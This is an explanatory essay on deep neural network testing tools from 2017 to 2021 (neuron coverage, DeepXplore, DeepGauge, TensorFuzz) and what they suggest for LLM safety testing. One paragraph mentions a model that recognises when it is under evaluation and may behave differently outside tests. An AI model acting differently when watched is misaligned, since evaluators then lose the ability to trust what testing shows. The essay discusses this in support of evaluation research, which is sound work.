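# What deep neural network testing (2017 to 2021) teaches LLM safety testing

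## What problems were the neural network testing tools built to solve?

Deep neural network testing is a branch of software engineering that looks for faults in programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built tools to test image classifiers, malware detectors and models that steer cars, taking most of their methods from ordinary software testing. People who test large language models (LLMs) for safety now face the same difficulties with systems that are harder to test.

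The ideas behind these tools predate deep neural networks. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked in 1975 what makes a set of tests sufficient, William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and metamorphic testing dates from 1998. Road accidents made the later work more urgent. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a testing tool for driving models, lists several accidents, including a Tesla crash that killed the driver after the camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, and a Google car that hit a bus in February 2016. By mid-2019, Zhang, Harman and colleagues had 144 papers to survey in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), and 85% of the field's papers had appeared since 2016.

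### What running the code leaves untested

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer holds many small units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write this as

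N(X) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ · Nᵢ(X) + b )

where Nᵢ(X) is the output of the i-th neuron in the previous layer, the wᵢ are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.2. Inputs of 0.5 and 2 give 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the neuron outputs zero and contributes nothing further on. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.5, and the neuron passes 0.5 to the next layer. That output is the neuron's activation. In an image classifier the first layer receives pixel values, and the last produces a score for each class.

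Training sets a neural network's weights. The programmer's code only specifies how to multiply and add, and it stays the same through training, even though the network's answers are worthless beforehand. Testers therefore learn little about a network from code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. In ordinary software, the decisions are written in the code. If a bug sits behind a condition that only one input value satisfies, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a coverage report will at least show that a line never ran. A coverage report can't expose a network's untested decisions this way, because they aren't written as separate lines of code.

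Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *DeepXplore*. They gave ten randomly chosen inputs to each of 15 networks, three for each of five data sets (handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps). The inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code on every network. Pei and colleagues also measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold on at least one input. With the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% on a large photograph classifier to 33.1% on a small digit classifier. They concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough the testing has been. The trial does show that code coverage is inadequate, since a score that reaches its maximum on any ten inputs cannot separate good tests from poor ones. It is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because a measure can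 be hard to raise and still have nothing to do with faults.

### The adequacy problem

A test suite is the set of inputs, with their pass or fail checks, that a tester runs on a system. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Testers still have to decide when to stop, which is called the adequacy problem. An adequacy criterion is a rule or score for judging how thorough a test suite is.

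Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for a criterion strong enough that testers could safely stop once they had met it. They proposed two conditions, which Zhu, Hall and May describe in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A criterion is reliable if all the test suites that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test suite that satisfies it reveals the error. If a criterion met both conditions, passing a single test suite that satisfied it would prove the program correct, because any error would make at least one such suite fail, and reliability means that all the others would fail too. Other researchers soon showed that no computable criterion meets both conditions, and the field turned to approximations.

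The familiar approximations are statement coverage, which requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage, which requires them to exercise every outcome of each decision in the program. Formally, a criterion is a function of the program, its specification and the test suite. It returns either yes or no, as a stopping rule, or a number between 0 and 1, as a measurement, and a threshold converts the number into a rule. In their teaching slides, Pezzè and Young (2007) give the example of a test suite that meets 85 of 100 obligations and so has 85% coverage, and they warn that coverage is only a proxy for thoroughness. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that passes "remains unclear", and that computing the score does not depend on whether anybody found the outputs correct.

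So the evidence for code coverage as a measure of test quality was uncertain before anyone applied it to a neural network, and it has not become stronger since. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined programs and test suites written by LLMs. It found that statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing (which grades tests by planted faults) were weak predictors of whether the tests find faults. This is only one setting, but the programs are ordinary code, whose lines do contain the program's decisions. Learned systems had no accepted criterion at all. Zhang and colleagues' table comparing traditional software testing with machine learning testing lists the adequacy criteria for machine learning as "unknown".

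### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a system's behaviour on an input is right or wrong. An oracle for a sorting program is easy to write, because a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and nothing is missing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the more usual case in industry, where no formal specification exists and a person has to inspect the outputs. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically. Far fewer had worked on judging the outputs, and the effort of judging them by hand held back the rest of test automation.

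This problem is severe for learned systems. Developers train a network to tell cats from dogs because nobody can write down the rule that separates them, so nobody can write that rule into a test either. Testers rely instead on human labels, which companies often buy from labelling firms. But labels exist only for inputs that somebody has collected and looked at, so a picture that a tool has just generated has none. Some inputs are hard even for experts to label. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional will struggle to say whether a file is malicious without running it. Testers also can't be sure that a generated input is still the kind the system is supposed to handle (input validity), or that the right answer is still the same after the change (label preservation).

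An oracle can accept incorrect behavior, which lets faults through, or reject correct behavior, which raises false alarms. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never makes the first mistake and complete if it never makes the second. Zhang and colleagues judge false alarms to be rare in ordinary testing but prevalent in machine learning testing, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting reliable oracles.

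### The borrowed answers and what they assume

Testers of neural networks took over three devices from ordinary software.

Coverage is meant to show whether a network has been tested enough. It counts the parts of the network, such as neurons, that the tests exercise, instead of lines of code. Users treat a low count as a sign that the tests have missed some of the network's learned behaviour.

A metamorphic relation addresses the oracle problem by stating how the output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a known way. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), and a self-driving car should steer much the same when the lighting changes. A violation signals an error even if nobody knows the correct value of either output. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reposting of the 1998 report that introduced the method, presents it as a way to test without assuming an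 oracle.

A mutant is a copy of the system with one deliberate fault, and a test suite "kills" it if at least one test gives different results on the mutant and the original. The mutation score, a second answer to the adequacy problem, is the share of mutants the suite kills, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

All three depend on construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what it is said to measure. Suppose a school tries to measure how well its pupils read by counting the library books each one borrows. The count is exact and repeatable, and it may track reading ability for a while, since keen readers borrow more. But pupils can borrow books without reading them, and some will if the school starts giving a prize for the highest count. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators first decide whether their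 claim concerns a criterion (roughly, something they can observe directly, like the number of loans) or a construct (something abstract, like reading ability), and that they state the claim explicitly before assessing the evidence for it.

Nobody disputes the neuron coverage figure itself, but the claim that it measures how thorough the testing was needs separate evidence, especially when a tool generates inputs to raise coverage. Similarly, a broken metamorphic relation has to indicate a real error, and planted faults have to represent the faults that occur naturally.

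### The same problems in LLM safety testing

LLM safety testing tries to establish broad, abstract claims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each model describing the tests it ran. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers safeguards against misuse, honesty, sycophancy and the capability for sabotage, among other topics. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, from 2026, Anthropic says it now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". This is a claim about the world, and no list of passed tests entails it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, points out that "safety" and "robustness" are abstract phenomena, and that measuring them reliably requires strong construct validity.

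The hardest systems to test are LLM agents, language models that take a series of actions through tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The table compares an agent with the two kinds of system the earlier tools tested.

| | Image classifier | Driving model | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | Camera frames | Instructions, documents and the results of its own earlier actions |
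| Output | One class from a fixed list | A steering angle | Free text and a sequence of tool calls |
| Usual source of the right answer | A human label | The angle a human driver chose | A check of the end state, a written rubric or a second LLM as judge |
| Acceptable answers | One | A narrow range | Many |
| Same input twice | Normally the same output | Normally the same output | Often a different output |
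| Where a failure shows | In the label | In the angle, or in where the car ends up | Sometimes only in the intermediate steps |

Most of the early evidence comes from the left side of this table. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 144 papers. Around 120 dealt with supervised learning, where each training input has a label, and only one tested reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions in sequence.

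Agent testing has almost the same adequacy problem. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that it has no widely accepted adequacy standard, so practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as sampling some runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Code coverage fails for the same reason as for neural networks, because the code around an agent does not contain its plan or its choice of tool. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests checked security, privacy, performance or similar requirements.

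Open-ended output makes the oracle much harder to supply. A request to summarise a contract has thousands of acceptable answers, so comparing the output with one stored answer is useless. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaking a goal such as safety into properties that a tester can check one at a time, for instance that the model must not produce offensive language or encourage harmful behaviour. A person or a machine still has to read the text. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls an evaluation automated when a machine grades the responses, and the grader is often another LLM. That grader is a test oracle. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that an incorrect oracle can reject valid behaviour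 or overlook a defect, so testers have to check the oracle too. NIST, the US standards institute, says in presenting its draft guidance on automated benchmarks that such evaluations cannot meet every objective.

An agent's final answer may also look fine when its conduct was not. An agent that handles loan applications could reach the right decision after opening records it had no permission to read. Huo and colleagues therefore want tests to check the trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results, which in software repair tasks often runs past 40 steps. The two problems overlap in *Skill Coverage* (2026), which counts a documented behaviour as covered only if the trajectory both brings about the relevant condition and contains enough evidence to judge what the agent did. This is stricter than classical coverage, which counts any line that ran, even if no check depended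 on it.

Random sampling adds a difficulty that was mostly absent when testing classifiers. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nothing has changed. Software engineers call this a flaky test. Dobslaw and colleagues point out that setting the sampling temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, does not reliably fix the problem. If a model does something dangerous on 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing it. A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

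Dobslaw and colleagues propose aggregated oracles, which give a single verdict on many runs of the same input. The rule for combining the runs should depend on the property. A test for a required file format should fail on a single violation, while a test for politeness might pass if most runs are polite. Three popular open-source testing frameworks that they examined in early 2025 could not combine runs and treated each one as a separate result. Failing on a single violation is usually the right rule for safety, but it requires the most runs.

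The last difference is that an LLM may recognise that it is being tested, which was not a concern with digit classifiers. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was under evaluation, which it did not always express in words. If such a model behaves differently outside the test, even a sound oracle and a thorough test suite will show only how it behaves when tested.

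## How did neuron coverage and the tools that maximised it work?

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage by comparing a neuron to a statement of code. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a statement they never run. Pei and colleagues argued that tests will likewise miss errors in what a neuron has learned to detect if they never activate that neuron. Their example is a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. Few photographs activate both strongly, so if the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, random testing will probably never show it.

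The illustration doesn't quite fit neuron coverage, which counts neurons one at a time. A photograph of a pale face and a photograph of a red car would together cover both neurons but leave the clown untested. Several later criteria were meant to close this gap by measuring pairs or groups of neurons.

### Counting active neurons

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T a test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold. Neuron coverage is then

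NCov(T) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|

where the bars mean "the number of". The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x". This must be a slip, because under the printed version an extra test could never raise the score, and the surrounding text counts every neuron that any input activates.

In the car-and-face network, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. Raising the threshold can lower coverage. Suppose the eight outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Coverage is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.25, where four neurons count as active, and 0.25 at a threshold of 0.75, where only two do. If a second picture activates two of the three neurons that the first left inactive at a threshold of 0, their combined coverage at that threshold is 7/8.

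A coverage figure means little without its threshold, and researchers did not settle on one. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments, and Tian and colleagues used 0.2 in DeepTest. Coverage also depends on how each neuron's output is calculated. Where layers produced values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. The strongest neuron in a layer then always passes the threshold, however weak its original output. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers. Tian and colleagues averaged each grid and treated the filter as one neuron, so a filter that responds strongly to one small patch of the road may still count as inactive.

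Pei and colleagues also checked whether activations depend on what an image shows. They ran 200 random pairs of digit images through a network of 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9. They took this to confirm that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned rules the tests have used. The result shows that different digits activate different neurons, but a tester could collect most of that variety with a few ordinary images of each digit, and errors are more likely on unusual images.

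### DeepXplore step by step

DeepXplore generates inputs that have no labels, so it finds errors by differential testing, which means running the same input through several programs written for the same purpose and looking for disagreements. If two networks classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers had already used the technique on C compilers and PDF viewers.

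The tool combines the search for disagreements with the search for inactive neurons:

1. It takes a seed input that all the models put in the same class, c.
2. It picks one model at random, model j, and tries to make that model disagree with the others.
3. It picks a neuron n that no test has activated so far and computes the joint objective

   Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is model k's confidence that input x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The objective grows when the other models stay confident in c, when model j loses confidence in c, and when the neuron's output rises. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.
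4. It computes the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction to change each pixel. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.
5. It alters the gradient to respect domain constraints, which keep the input realistic.
6. It moves the input a small step along the altered gradient and runs the models again. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until model j disagrees with the others, then saves the input, updates its record of covered neurons and goes on to the next seed.

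The process ends when coverage reaches a target that the user has set.

In an invented example, the two other models start with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in "car", model j has 0.9, and the neuron outputs 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.8. Some steps later, the confidences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and the neuron outputs 0.5, so the objective is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.35. The coverage term contributed only 0.05 of the 0.55 increase. Unless λ₂ or the neuron's output is larger than this, the search mainly increases disagreement between the models.

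DeepXplore uses the constraints in step 5 to keep its inputs valid. For images, Pei and colleagues let the tool lighten or darken the whole picture evenly, cover part of it with one small rectangle, or add several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It could not remove any, so the app kept working.

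### What the DeepXplore experiments support

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on the 15 networks described earlier, with 2,000 seeds per run, and found thousands of disagreements. The count per network ranged from 789 for one of the PDF malware detectors to 2,000 for each of the three Android detectors. On average, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find each disagreement. In one case, a driving model correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was made slightly darker.

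Pei and colleagues acknowledge that differential testing misses any mistake that all the models share and works poorly on models that are nearly the same. When they trained two digit classifiers on data sets that differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 100 differing images it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257.

The disagreements are good evidence that the networks made errors, but they do not show that neuron coverage is useful. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. A tool that searches for uncovered neurons should do well on this comparison whether or not covering them helps find faults. Pei and colleagues also retrained three networks that classify digits,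 using 100 generated images, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with random or adversarial images. This result is more useful, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the coverage term from that of the disagreement term.

One experiment isolates the effect of DeepXplore's coverage term. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 digit images with the term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and then on (λ₂ = 1), and did this three times.

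| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Average distance from seed, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, even with ten times the weight it had in the main digit experiment. The number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%.

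Pei and colleagues regard this as a success because diversity rose by 7% to 30%. They argue, fairly, that a raw count of disagreements is a poor measure, because a tool can produce many with the same cause by making tiny changes to one bad image. But they measure diversity by adding up the pixel differences between each generated image and its own seed, without comparing the generated images with each other. The experiment only allowed the tool to lighten or darken the whole image, so a higher diversity score mostly means that the tool changed the brightness more. To show that the coverage term finds a wider variety of faults, they would have needed to group the disagreements by cause and count the groups, which they didn't do in this experiment.

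### Coverage and steering angles

DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, takes photographs of roads and applies changes such as blurring, rotation and higher contrast. It combines the changes two at a time and keeps a new image only if it activates neurons that earlier images did not. This guided search raised coverage efficiently. For the image-processing part of the driving model Chauffeur, 100 seed photographs covered 46% of the neurons. Applying the changes one at a time reached 75% coverage with 7,000 images, while the guided search reached 88% with 254. On one part of another model, Rambo, the seeds alone covered 97%, so the search could add very little.

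Tian and colleagues also tested whether neuron coverage is related to how the car behaves. For each photograph, they measured the share of neurons it activated and the steering angle the model chose, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two. This correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if the quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for a third model, Epoch. All three results were statistically significant, and they concluded that neuron coverage is correlated with the diversity of inputs and outputs and can guide testing.

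The figures do not support so strong a claim. Two of the three correlations are very weak and have the opposite sign to the third. With enough photographs, even a correlation that weak is statistically significant. Within Chauffeur, the correlation was 0.28 for the image-processing part and −0.10 for the part that chooses the angle.

Even Epoch's correlation of 0.78 between coverage and steering angle is hard to interpret as a sign of diversity. The angles are signed, with right turns negative and left turns positive, so coverage tends to rise as the steering moves from hard right to hard left. If coverage measured how good a test image is, sharp left turns would tend to be the best tests for Epoch and sharp right turns the worst. Coverage also depends only on how many neurons an image activates, not on which ones. Two images that activate different halves of a network therefore have the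 same coverage, although DeepTest assumes that the network behaves similarly on inputs with similar coverage.

Most importantly, the correlation is between neuron coverage and the steering angle the model outputs, which may be right or wrong. DeepTest looks for wrong angles separately, using metamorphic relations. A test of coverage as an adequacy criterion would compare many test suites of the same size to see whether those with higher coverage expose more faults.

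### Dividing a neuron's range: DeepGauge

Neuron coverage at a low threshold was very easy to satisfy. Excluding fully connected layers, where some neurons are hard to activate, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on digit classifiers in under eight seconds from nine seed images. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a few inputs from the training data are enough to satisfy the criterion. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) credits Sun's group with the finding that 25 random digit images activate nearly every neuron. Pei and colleagues had found the same defect in code coverage. A high threshold avoids this problem, since at 0.75 the full set of 10,000 test digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons, but nobody had a principled reason for choosing 0.75.

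In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron, from its lowest to its highest output on the training data. They called the outputs inside this range the major function region and those outside it the corner-case region, and they expected defects in both.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, A and B. During training, A's output ranged from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 2. Three test images give outputs of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, and 0.3, 1.9 and 0.4 for B.

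| Criterion | What it counts | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Split each training range into k equal sections; share of sections reached | 2 of 4 for A and 2 of 4 for B, so 50% |
| Boundary coverage | Share of the regions below and above the training ranges that the tests reach | 1 of 4, so 25% |
| Strong activation coverage | The same, but only for the regions above | 1 of 2, so 50% |
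| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for some test | 2 of 2, so 100% |
| Top-k patterns, k = 1 | Number of different combinations of most active neurons | 2 |

The third image raises A to 1.2, above its highest value in training, so it accounts for all of the boundary coverage. It is also the only image on which A is more active than B.

These criteria are much harder to satisfy. On two large photograph classifiers, 5,000 ordinary test images gave boundary coverage of only 2.8% and 4.1%. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on prioritising tests, points out that almost all single tests get the same k-multisection score, because a single input puts each neuron in at most one section. A tester can use the criterion to compare whole test suites, but not to choose between two individual images.

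To test whether coverage under these criteria is related to faults, Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. They generated the images with four existing attacks because they had no method of their own for generating tests to suit the criteria, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes. For a digit classifier with 148 neurons, one attack raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% (with k = 10,000), boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of finding defects.

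The experiment's design undermines this conclusion because it compared coverage on the 10,000 original images with coverage on those same images plus 10,000 adversarial ones. Adding images to a set can't lower its coverage and will usually raise it, whatever the images are. A fair comparison would have added 10,000 more ordinary images to the original set, so that both sets were the same size.

Some of the numbers are close to counts of the images tested. On the photograph classifier ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns. Adding 5,000 adversarial images from one of the attacks raised the count to 9,998. Nearly every image had its own pattern, so almost any new image would have raised the count. The number of images also limits how many of a neuron's 10,000 sections a test can reach, since 5,000 images can reach at most half of them, however well a tester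 chooses the images.

However, on two of the three models that classify digits, adding the 10,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, left strong activation coverage unchanged to one decimal place. Evidently, images built to cause errors can cause them without pushing neurons above their usual range.

### Pairs of neurons: the MC/DC-style criteria

Sun and colleagues borrowed from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter standard from ordinary software testing that aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. A decision in a program often depends on several conditions, and MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome independently. For example, to show the effect of "a > 3" in the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", a tester needs two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes.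 If b is not 0 and c is not 4, the decision is true when a is above 3 and false otherwise. Four well-chosen cases are enough for all three conditions.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if the condition neuron changes sign between the inputs (from active to inactive, or the reverse), every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the decision neuron changes sign. Three further criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value.

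The paper's example is a network with three neurons in its first hidden layer. Their values before the activation function are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input, and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first neuron changes sign, because the paper counts 0 as positive. The decision neuron in the next layer also changes sign, from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover the pair made up of the first neuron and the decision neuron.

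But the first neuron did not cause the change. The decision neuron adds 2 times the first neuron's output, −7 times the second's and 1 times the third's. The second neuron rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign, which lowered the decision neuron's value by 14. If only the first neuron had switched off, the decision neuron would have gone from 0.8 to 0, which is not a change of sign under the paper's definition. True MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, but sign-sign coverage fixes only their signs, so it can attribute to one neuron a change that another caused.

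Sign-sign coverage is still stricter than neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. A pair is covered only if its decision neuron is active for one of the two inputs, so a test suite with full sign-sign coverage also activates every decision neuron. It also requires many more tests, because two adjacent 100-neuron layers contain 200 neurons but 10,000 pairs.

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two very similar images that the network put in different classes. They treat this as evidence that the criterion is useful. However, their generator looked for the smallest possible difference between the two images in each pair, which is by itself a good way to find adversarial examples. Without a run that searched for close pairs and ignored coverage,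 the results can't show how much the criterion contributed.

### Coverage without a percentage: TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, which had found many serious bugs in ordinary software, and did not measure coverage as a percentage. A fuzzer makes random changes to inputs from a collection, and adds a changed input to the collection if it makes the program do something new. In ordinary software, this usually means running a part of the code that no earlier input had run.

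TensorFuzz records a list of activations for each input, often only those of the last layer or the one before it. It then measures the distance to the most similar list in its collection, and the input counts as new if that distance exceeds a limit the user sets. Suppose the collection contains one input with activations (0.2, 0.9) and the limit is 0.5. The fuzzer would discard an input with activations (0.3, 0.8), which is 0.14 away, but keep one with (0.9, 0.1), which is 1.06 away, for further changes. The method works on almost any kind of network and takes combinations of activations into account. It gives no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

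Odena and Goodfellow compared the fuzzer with random search in three trials:

- They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce an invalid number. The fuzzer triggered the error in all ten runs. Random search did not trigger it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.
- They reduced the precision of another digit classifier from 32 to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. By making limited changes to test images, the fuzzer found disagreements for about 70% of the images they tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none.
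- They trained a small language model on Shakespeare and tried to make it produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours the fuzzer obtained six of them and random search obtained one. Both methods made the model repeat words.

These trials provide better evidence than the other tools' experiments because they compare searches with and without coverage guidance and count failures. The evidence is still limited, because Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault in the first trial themselves, and the third was a single run of each method with ten target words. The trials suggest that novelty in the activations can help a search find failures, which is a narrower claim than the one Pei and colleagues made. They give no reason to think that a test suite with a high coverage score has tested a network thoroughly.

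Researchers kept proposing both kinds of measure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and lists nearly fifty criteria based on the internals of ordinary layered networks. One well-known family, surprise coverage, measures how far each test's activations are from those of the training data, and gives a test suite a higher score for covering more of the range from familiar to strange. Guo and colleagues write that researchers commonly assume that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. They link a slight fall in the number of papers in 2021 to growing doubts about whether the criteria were reliable.

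## Does higher neuron coverage mean a better test suite?

Advocates of neuron coverage have made three claims: that test suites with higher coverage find more faults, that their inputs are more diverse, and that retraining a network on tests that raise coverage makes it more robust, meaning that it is better at keeping its answer when an input changes slightly. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, ten thousand near-copies of one adversarial image would expose many errors without being diverse, while a varied set of easy photographs might expose none. From 2019 onwards, several groups tested the claims separately, and most of their results were evidence against them.

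### Why the size of the test suite matters

The DeepGauge experiment compared a set of ordinary images with a larger set made by adding adversarial ones, but did not control for the size of the set. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) added that control in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. They took 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on a network called ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images raised it to 64.50%. The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more even though they produced far fewer errors, since the network classifies about 91% of ordinary images correctly.

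When each neuron's range is divided into 1,000 sections, as it was here, almost any new image will fill some empty ones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, reported that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while the available natural images cover it very sparsely. They argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. Their work was preliminary, but it fits DeepXplore's results, in which turning on the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements.

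Adversarial images can also raise coverage by pushing neurons outside their usual range, whether or not the network then makes a mistake. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) perturbed 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the Carlini–Wagner attack without changing the network's predictions. On ResNet-50, these harmless images added 3.33 percentage points of boundary coverage to what the training data had reached, while the full set of 10,000 ordinary test images added nothing. Two other networks showed the same pattern. Harmless images made with a different attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), added no boundary coverage, so the increase depended on the kind of perturbation and did not indicate errors.

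A fair test therefore has to keep the number of inputs fixed and vary the share that expose faults.

### Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

Chen and colleagues ran this test for more than six months on nine combinations of network and data set, covering photographs, driving and speech. For each combination and each method of altering inputs, they built 500 test suites of the same size, each mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs, which should be clearly positive if coverage tracks the ability to expose faults.

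The table gives some of the results for suites of 1,000 inputs.

| Network and altered inputs | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits, Carlini–Wagner attack | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner attack | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 |
| VGG-19, large photographs, Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dave, driving, changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
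| Chauffeur, driving, blocked patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words, audio attack | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 |

The correlation for neuron coverage never exceeded 0.34 in any of the 29 cases. K-multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in one case and a negative one in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation in five cases. On Chauffeur, two criteria from the DeepGauge paper ranked the same 500 suites in almost opposite orders.

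The choice of attack also changed the results. On ResNet-20, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but only 0.14 with the share from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM, unlike the other three image attacks they used, is not designed to keep the change small. Large changes push more neurons beyond their training range, so a criterion that responds to the size of the change will look good in an experiment that relies on FGSM.

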